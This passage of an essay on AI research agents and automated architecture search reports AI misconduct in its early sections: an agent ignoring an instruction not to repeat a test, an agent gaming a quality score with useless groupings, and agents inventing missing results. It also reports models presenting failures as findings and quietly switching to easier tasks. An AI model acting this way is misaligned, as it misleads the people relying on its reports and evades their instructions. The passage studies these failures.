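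The agents also wasted many trials. One agent was told not to test training for 100 rounds again because it made the results worse, but it still did so at least six times, arguing that the circumstances had changed. The engineer's scheme avoided such repeats by giving every design a number and reusing stored results. Avoiding them is much harder when an agent can write any code, since two programs can look different and test the same idea. In another run, eleven trials in a row failed because the scoring program ran out of time, and the agent carried on until a person intervened.

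The agent also found that it could raise the quality score by making more and smaller groups, until many contained a single book and were useless to customers. Chandran and colleagues added rules and further measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three targets. They regard building an agent that questions its own measure of success as the most fundamental unsolved problem. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) similarly argues that such loops work well when people can trust the objective, and that a broken measure should lead to a check of the measurements instead of another round of optimisation. Nobody has a trusted measure of human-level AI, so a search for it would be especially exposed to this problem.

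The agents' narrowness had one striking exception. The map covered only about 17 percent of the catalogue, because the other books had no recorded purchases alongside another title. Nobody had mentioned this gap as a problem or asked for a fix, but during an unrelated experiment the agent proposed placing those books by their text alone. The next version of the map covered all of them.

### A community of 936 agents

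Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that came close to the research community Karpathy proposed. They had 936 agents from 35 laboratories do research for twelve weeks (Maier 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). People chose the topics and supplied hardware and money, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on language models of up to 14 billion parameters, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they set up themselves.

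The agents were good at checking one another's work as long as they ran the code. When they recalculated the main findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its editor once read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes, including a program that was looking up the answers.

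Reviewers who read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty papers, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these openly discussed the limitation. An editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. Only these tests could show which of the 156 major criticisms were correct, and about half (77) overturned the paper's main conclusion.

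The agents were also poor at interpreting results. In 68 percent of the 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Agents would need much better judgement to run a search that should halt at the first near-miss.

The agents' papers were stronger on rigour than on novelty. Two language models compared 202 of them with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale, and the human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty. The novelty gap is small, and language models may not be good judges of novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a strict procedure for repeating experiments.

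A second comparison dealt with continual learning, which is one of the best reasons to search for new designs and was the agents' most popular subject. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers accepted at leading conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

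This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because conferences reject most submissions and prefer new methods, while the agents' studies had passed no such selection. A laboratory that runs a mass experiment also cares about its best result, not its average. Eleven percent of 125 studies is about 14 improvements in twelve weeks, and a single very good one would be enough. But the agents seldom built on each other's successes. Their citation chains did not exceed the length expected by chance, so the community worked more like a set of separate trials than a guided search.

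### What sameness costs

When Ahmad and colleagues let agents see each other's scores, the agents converged on an early leader instead of exploring alternatives. Many also ran on the same few models, with about two thirds on versions of Claude, so they had the same blind spots.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that the quality of each agent's idea follows a bell curve, and that half of the variance comes from what the agents share, such as the model they run on and the papers they have read. These shared factors raise or lower all the ideas together, so adding agents improves the best idea only through the half that differs between them. If the agents were independent, the best of 936 ideas would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With half of the variance shared, it is 2.3 above, about as good as the best idea from 55 independent agents.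 If four fifths of the variance is shared, 936 agents do about as well as eight independent ones.

A laboratory with many similar agents might gain more from making them different than from adding more of them. In the search by Liu and colleagues, giving the agents different scientific backgrounds helped even though they all ran on the same model. But nobody has measured how much real agents have in common, and a better model would improve all the agents' ideas at once.

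Crowding could also weaken the warning from near-misses. When many agents work on variants of one design, near-misses would tend to cluster among similar designs, which can make it less likely that any near-miss appears before a dangerous design.

Several groups are trying to organise agents so that they keep exploring. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) argues that most systems follow a single line of research or obey one central planner, and so struggle to pursue several directions at once or remember which ones failed. Its agents form their own teams instead. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes copying the institutions of science, with laboratories, conferences and reviewers who decide before work begins which proposals get compute. A human would set the budget and announce the topics. The designers could vary things that are hard to change in human science, such as the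 share of researchers who take big risks, and measure the effect.

Another approach is to tell each agent to reflect on its research from time to time. Station, the system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), prompts agents to consider whether they have a long-term plan or are only reacting to the latest result, and whether an outside researcher would find their recent ideas new and interesting.

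An agent may not be able to tell whether its idea is new. In the experiments of *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Code repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. Such a schedule gradually reduces the size of the adjustments made during training, and researchers have used it for years. The agents did propose varied ideas in the early rounds, but once something worked, they narrowed their search to trying every setting and averaging the predictions of several models. Those methods reliably raise a score a little, which makes them attractive to an agent that only has to raise its score.

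### Whether more compute would help

If agents lack good ideas, giving them more chips should make little difference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ResearchArena, a simple set-up in which an agent chooses a research question, runs the experiments and writes the paper with only brief guidelines. The three agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science subjects, 117 in all.

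An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, against 5.42 for a typical human submission to a leading conference. But its scores barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones. When Zhang and colleagues had agents review the code and results as well, the scores fell. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference, and their main weakness was the experiments.

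| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the planned experiments | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Average number of experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments, properly finished the fewest of its papers, and sometimes invented the missing numbers. Codex reported its work most honestly, partly because it attempted little and described many of its papers as pilot studies. In a mass experiment, invented results are worse than missing ones because later agents may build on them.

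Zhang and colleagues then had Codex repeat its eight GPU-based subjects on much faster chips. Its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that experiment design, not compute, was the bottleneck. This is a narrow test, because Codex planned the fewest experiments and so had the least use for faster chips. But other figures from the study also suggest that compute was not the bottleneck. Kimi Code took only about four hours per paper, a third of Claude Code's time, despite planning more experiments. FARS, a commercial system that reportedly spent about $1,040 per paper, got a lower average score than Claude Code did in a study that spent about $9 per paper.

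Experiments with more generous budgets had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had almost unlimited computing for reasoning and a large budget for experiments. They managed the GPUs and fixed their programs without help, and experts found their first hypotheses interesting. When the experiments refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to think of anything new. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open scientific problems with no time limit and up to five attempts, and none of the 105 submissions met the scientists' standard. The agents often noticed that they had missed a requirement, then wrote a note about it instead of fixing the work, or switched to an easier task without saying so.

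Compute still matters in architecture search, because a laboratory has to test designs at larger sizes to know whether they work. But a laboratory with plenty of chips could waste most of them. In *Automating ML for Science*, the agents often left their GPUs idle and ran experiments one at a time when they could have run them together.

The newest models have some of the same weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI gives models the kind of work its own staff do and grades the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra limited output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures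 as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, from November, in which none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own work to better work by people. That preference would be a serious fault in a search where agents choose which designs to pursue. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, up from 65 percent for its predecessor in October. If the two rounds are comparable, a single new version removed about half of the shortfall, so these weaknesses may not be permanent.

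### Theory is speeding up too

In mathematics, AI has advanced far faster than these results would suggest. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was not mainly finding lucky counterexamples.

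OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on October 6. It withdrew three and revised 14 within a day, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). Some of the solutions were far from routine. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be less related. The model was recombining existing ideas, as in the engineer's library, but it had to identify where an old idea would fit.

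The difference in checking probably explains much of the contrast with the agents' machine learning research. A computer can check a formal proof without the error that makes small training runs misleading. A correct proof also needs no further testing, whereas a design that works in a small network still has to work at full size. An AI system can therefore make many attempts at a proof and discard the failures, with no risk of picking one that only looked good by chance. The mathematical problems were also given in advance, while the agents in ResearchArena had to choose a worthwhile question themselves.

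A list of solved problems leaves out the many failed attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to attempt 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and each answer had to pass the proof checker Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. Even if it spent the full budget on all 68, each solution cost about $10,000, a very low price for a result that mathematicians had wanted and failed to find.

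All this complicates the claim that mass experiment would be faster than theory. When the engineer made that argument, machines could increase the number of experiments, but only people worked on theory. Now machines can also make many attempts at proofs, which usually need far less compute than training a large network. A better theory would also make experiments more efficient by narrowing the choices they have to cover.

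Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, however, a theory of intelligence does not yet have a written statement to prove. Someone would first have to find the right definitions and decide which results matter, and the agents' research papers were weakest in this kind of judgement. Narrower questions are easier to state, such as how much data a particular learning method needs, or whether one type of network can do everything another can. AI could make rapid progress on these without finding a theory of intelligence.

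In mathematics, language models are already far more than the research aids Byrnes expected them to remain. If intelligence has a simple core, as Byrnes believes, an AI system might work out much of it theoretically and need only a few training runs to confirm it. Theory would then beat mass experiment, and there might be very few near-misses along the way.

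## Where AI progress has come from, and how varied its designs are

Research agents have a short record, but people have been improving neural networks for decades. If experiment is faster than theory, most of the important advances should have come from trials. If broad searches produce many weaker designs before a strong one, the systems people have built so far should show some of that variety.

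### How people found the main advances

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a memory after each word. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), invented in 1997. Researchers had already added attention to such networks to let them look back at earlier words. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google suspected that attention could replace recurrence entirely. A network without recurrence could process all the words of a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Uszkoreit (2017) reported in Google's announcement, *Transformer*, that the new design beat recurrent networks at translating English into German.

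The idea began as an intuition, and experiments turned it into a design. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Uszkoreit and seven co-authors varied the parts of the transformer one at a time and measured how well each version translated. A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. A version with one head scored 0.9 points below the best, but too many heads also lowered the score. Theory supplied a few details, such as how to scale the numbers that attention uses to compare words. These tend to grow with the size of the network, so the team divided them by a square root to keep them in a useful range. The essay *you could have invented transformers* attributes the design to a huge amount of trial and error, and gives students an invented history because the real one would not help them.

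The published trials used little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) calculated that all the training runs in the transformer paper used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. The $4.1 billion cluster described earlier does that much calculation in about a second. Barnett also catalogued 36 techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

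This is encouraging for mass experiment because it means important ideas can show promise in small trials. But Barnett could count only published experiments, so the count leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work that showed whether a technique still helped in large models. The trials are also getting bigger. Among techniques that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year.

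Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no training compute. Some techniques reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so a proof can replace a training run. Theory beats experiment for these techniques, but they only make an existing design run faster.

Gated activations are a clearer case of experiment without theory. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, changed the MLP layers so that one set of numbers controls how much of another set passes through. The engineer's imagined library already contained this idea, since LSTMs have gates and another group had used similar ones in a different kind of network in 2017. With the basic gate, the average score on a set of language tests rose from 72.76 to 73.95. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the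 Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons for it are still poorly understood. By then a version of the gate was standard in leading models.

Another advance came from correcting a measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and advised developers with more compute to use most of it to train larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training data should grow as fast as model size. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced the Kaplan team's error mainly to the small scale of its experiments and to details such as which parameters to count.

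People had reasons for trying each of these ideas, but experiments decided which ones to keep, and explanations came later or not at all. This history is much more like the steam engine's than the atomic bomb's. It supports the view that experiment comes before theory, but it is weaker evidence about mass experiment, because a few skilled people with good hunches about where to look chose these trials.

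### Most published improvements disappear

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, and companies had adopted very few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of these changes. They reimplemented each one in the same codebase, kept the training settings the same and, with a few exceptions, held either the parameters or the compute roughly constant. The standard transformer had 223 million parameters. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens, then tested it on language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also trained each version to translate.

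Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference. Those that helped tended to be small, such as a new activation function, or to make the model slower or add parameters. Several other helpful changes had originated in the same code they were using, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the programming. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had developed from the original transformer, was not among those that helped.

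Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions for mistakes, and the six who replied all found the code correct. The fixed settings are a better objection than possible mistakes in the code, because a new design may need its own settings, and many people had already tuned the standard transformer for several years.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a baseline model of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance. Six of the changes appeared to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the improvements were convincing after correcting for the number of comparisons. The better one, Softpick, raised the average score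 on 12 benchmarks by 0.9 points. The other failed to train at three billion parameters in all three attempts.

Nearly all of these changes had come with a published claim of improvement, so a laboratory that trusted such claims would mostly adopt changes whose apparent gains were noise, as the earlier calculations about noisy tests would predict. Zhao and colleagues also found that the order of the promising changes at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict their order at three billion. The rank correlation was −0.27, compared with 0.97 in Composer's easier test. One new form of attention had a loss only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks, so a search based only on loss would have rated it almost as good as the baseline.

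### Separating design from scale

While researchers were trying these changes, companies were also training much larger models. To separate the two effects, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that even a perfect model would make. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. Since compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth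 rates. If methods doubled the effective parameters every 20 months and the effective data every 20 months, they would double the effective compute every 10 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by half every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or about 2.7-fold each year. At that rate, the total gain over nine years would be about 7,400-fold. Their total for 2014 to 2023, based on the ten best versions of their formula instead of one, is about 22,000-fold. The compute used in leading training runs grew far more over the same period, about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scale and the rest to better methods. They estimated that the transformer alone was worth about seven times as much compute (plausible range 3 to 46 times), or nearly two years of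 ordinary progress.

The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows a saving that large. The method also assumes that every laboratory has equally good techniques at any given time. Companies with better techniques may also have more compute, which would make the effects of the two hard to separate using the formula.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

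Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 21.7-fold gain. Combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because the improvements overlapped. Published estimates for techniques they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

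Most of the gap seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. They extrapolated this difference to the compute budgets of leading models in 2023, where replacing the LSTM with an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule contributed a further factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, which multiply to a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, replacing the LSTM accounts for 72 percent of this total, and adding the Chinchilla rule brings the share to 88 percent.

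Small experiments miss such gains because the gains grow with compute. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for an old design and C^(−b) for a new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a, the factor by which the new design saves compute grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). When a is 0.7 times b, every tenfold increase in compute doubles this factor. In that case, a new design that was half as efficient as the old one at 10^17 FLOP, about what ASI-Arch spent on each early trial, would match it at 10^18 FLOP. At GPT-4's budget it would be about 160 times as efficient, but a search that relied on the small trials would have rejected it.

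Small experiments might have missed even the transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes, although Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer well ahead even in small models. The Chinchilla rule certainly needed large experiments. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected Kaplan's mistake sooner because it mattered little until models became huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive training runs.

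ArchSpace's comparisons at several sizes could reveal designs that improve faster with scale, but a small error in the slope becomes a very large one when extrapolated to full size. The same problem weakens Gundlach and colleagues' result. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for leading models extrapolates across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has put as much work into scaling LSTMs as into scaling transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

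If they are roughly right, however, Ho's original method counts one discovery as steady progress. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved them since the switch.

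The record of AI progress has a few very large gains and many tiny ones, so it looks more like a Pareto distribution than a bell curve. If gains follow a Pareto distribution, extra trials are valuable, but only if the search can recognise a large gain. The largest gains in this record grew with scale, so they would be harder to recognise in small trials.

### Newer estimates

More recent estimates of the speed of progress vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every entry is documented and the data stay the same, so the records isolate improvements in design and training. Together with earlier progress since GPT-2, they imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. In the contest's medium-sized category, most records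 only slightly improved on the previous one.

At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) Much of that progress may come from imitation, because a small model can learn from the output of a stronger one. Ho gives the older example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. Imitation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't produce the first model that has them.

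Ho's own best guess is now that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate covers all stages of training, including the later stages that teach models to reason. Ho doubts that architecture explains most of the improvement. At that rate, models would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the designs of those two models are not very different. Better data probably explains a large share.

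| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | A small model with fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known techniques, at the scale of leading models | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Least compute that matches an earlier score | 60-fold |

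Byrnes's estimate for design is the lowest. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small system by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and more efficient programming for 2.5. These are rough guesses by someone with no experience of training language models, as Byrnes admits, but they show that architecture could have played only a small part in a large improvement.

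Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the best recent comparison of design and scale in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each model's score came from compute, progress shared by all developers, the company's own methods and factors specific to that model. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributed a factor of only 7.5.

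For smaller models, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on the test fell 50-fold. Some companies were consistently more efficient than others, and even within one company the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. These differences include the effects of data, fine-tuning and specialisation as well as architecture, so they don't show that the companies had very different designs.

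The study ends in March 2025, so it mostly predates the growth of reasoning training. Ho notes that capabilities then kept improving for about a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Scale was the main source of progress for a decade but may not remain so. If its role shrinks, architecture won't necessarily become more important.

### Many variants of one family

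Companies with closed models publish little about their designs, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that all models at the time used the basic transformer, with adjustments. The designs of open-weight models are better known because anyone can download and inspect them. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, finds leading models surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2 from 2019, though developers have changed how the network represents the position of words, made attention use less memory and added Shazeer's gates.

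The most visible change is the mixture of experts. It replaces each large MLP layer with many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each word, so the network can have more parameters without needing much more compute. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* reports that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a transformer of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this design cuts compute by about a factor of two.

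Hybrids are a more substantial departure. They replace most attention layers with linear attention or with state-space layers such as Mamba, whose fixed-size memory works somewhat like a recurrent network's. In late 2023, Mamba and a similar design, Striped Hyena, led many researchers to ask whether language models needed full attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes hybrids as seemingly spreading everywhere at once, and lists Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba, Kimi Linear from Moonshot, Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia and Granite 4 from IBM. Upstage's Solar Open 2, with 250 billion parameters, has three linear attention layers for each standard one. A hybrid can also use a mixture of experts, because that changes a different part of the network.

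Hybrids are good evidence that the standard transformer is not the only design that works at large scale. But they keep some full attention and alternate attention or its substitutes with MLP layers, so they are better described as unusual transformers than as a separate kind of design.

Text diffusion is a more radical change to how language models write. An ordinary language model writes one word after another, whereas a diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and improves the whole passage in several steps. *Beyond Standard LLMs*, an article from late 2025, lists text diffusion among the main alternatives but notes that the largest and most capable open-weight models were still transformers that write word by word. The start-up Inception Labs released a family of diffusion models named Mercury in 2025. Their main attraction was speed, with quality close to that of other companies'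 small, fast models. Mercury trains and writes differently from ordinary language models, but its core architecture is still a transformer.

So the record shows many variants of one family and a few hybrids. The number of developers can make the designs seem more varied than they are. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight architectures from January and February 2026 alone, but they were not ten independent attempts to design an intelligent machine.

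This matters for the claim that many designs would appear before a dangerous one. Capability rose through a long series of weaker systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, but these were mostly smaller transformers trained on less data. Scaling would have produced them even if nobody had tried another architecture.

### Why developers chose the same design

The simplest explanation is that the transformer is the best design anyone has found. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this, at least against the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Its success at so many tasks also makes it a safe choice. But it may not be better than designs nobody has tested at scale. The spread of hybrids also suggests that full attention, the transformer's most distinctive part, is needed in fewer layers than people once thought.

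Another explanation is hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, and that specialised chips make other ideas increasingly expensive to try. The transformer suited graphics processors from the start, and chip makers have since adapted their products to it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead developers to neglect designs such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run.

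Hardware can't fully explain why the transformer beat the LSTM, though. Gundlach and colleagues counted the operations each network needed, not the time it took, so running well on parallel chips gave the transformer no advantage in their comparison. Hardware may still have had an indirect effect by determining which design people spent years improving.

Companies have financial and practical reasons to keep using designs that already work. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to choose a design whose behaviour it can predict at that scale. Its software, chips and engineers' experience all fit the transformer, and copying a rival's published improvement is cheaper than starting again. For example, ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI built DeepSeek's sparse attention, which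 skips many of the comparisons between words, into its GLM-5 model in February 2026. A new architecture has to compete with a heavily tuned transformer, and as Narang and colleagues found, even small changes often fail when moved to unfamiliar code.

These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the record how much each contributes. The transformer probably beat the designs of 2017 on merit, then gained a lead in hardware and experience that makes later comparisons unfair to its rivals. The growth of hybrids shows that this lead is not absolute. Developers have adopted other layers when doing so offered a clear practical benefit, such as more efficient processing of long texts, and let them keep most of the existing design.

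A broad search will probably find more transformers if designs have converged on them mainly because of merit. If the main causes are hardware and habit, there may be good designs that companies have had little reason to look for, and thousands of automated trials could be the cheapest way to find them. But a search would have much of the same bias if it ran on the same chips, started from the same published papers and gave every design the same short training time. Scoring designs by operations instead of time would remove some of that bias, but the winner might run slowly on any chip a company can buy.

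## Models and forecasts of how fast mass experiment could go

How soon a broad search would find a good design outside the transformer family depends on how many trials a laboratory can run and how well it chooses them. Forecasters usually model research output (Y) as depending on research labour (L), the work of people and AI agents, and experiment compute (C), the computing power available for trials. The main unknown is how well one input can replace the other.

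### Labour and compute

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about 2 percent more labour per unit of compute when the elasticity is 2, but only about half a percent more when it is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a).

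Suppose that a is 0.5, both inputs start at 1 and compute stays fixed. The table gives the output for different amounts of labour.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 30 at an elasticity of 2 and by 10 at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, output can at most double, however much labour is added, because the extra researchers lack the chips to test their ideas.

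Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands, so a thousandfold increase in labour seems possible. But a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so some of the extra labour would come at the expense of C.

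The elasticity matters for the speed claim because it measures how far thinking can replace trials. If it is high, a million AI researchers could work out many answers on paper, which favours theory. If it is low, they need experiments, which favours mass experiment but also makes the search slow, since adding agents achieves little without adding chips.

But compute won't stay fixed for long. If labour and compute both rise a hundredfold, output does too, whatever the elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory that kept its share would have a hundred times as much compute in just under four years.

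### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of total spending on the two. This implies that compute can replace labour fairly easily.

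Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different second input, the number of experiments near the size of a leading AI model that each company could afford. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

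Neither estimate is strong evidence. There were only 27 yearly observations, and the companies had not published how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so the second estimate depends on how staff numbers changed with prices and model size. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments about 90 percent. Both results could have been distorted if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

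### Smaller and better experiments

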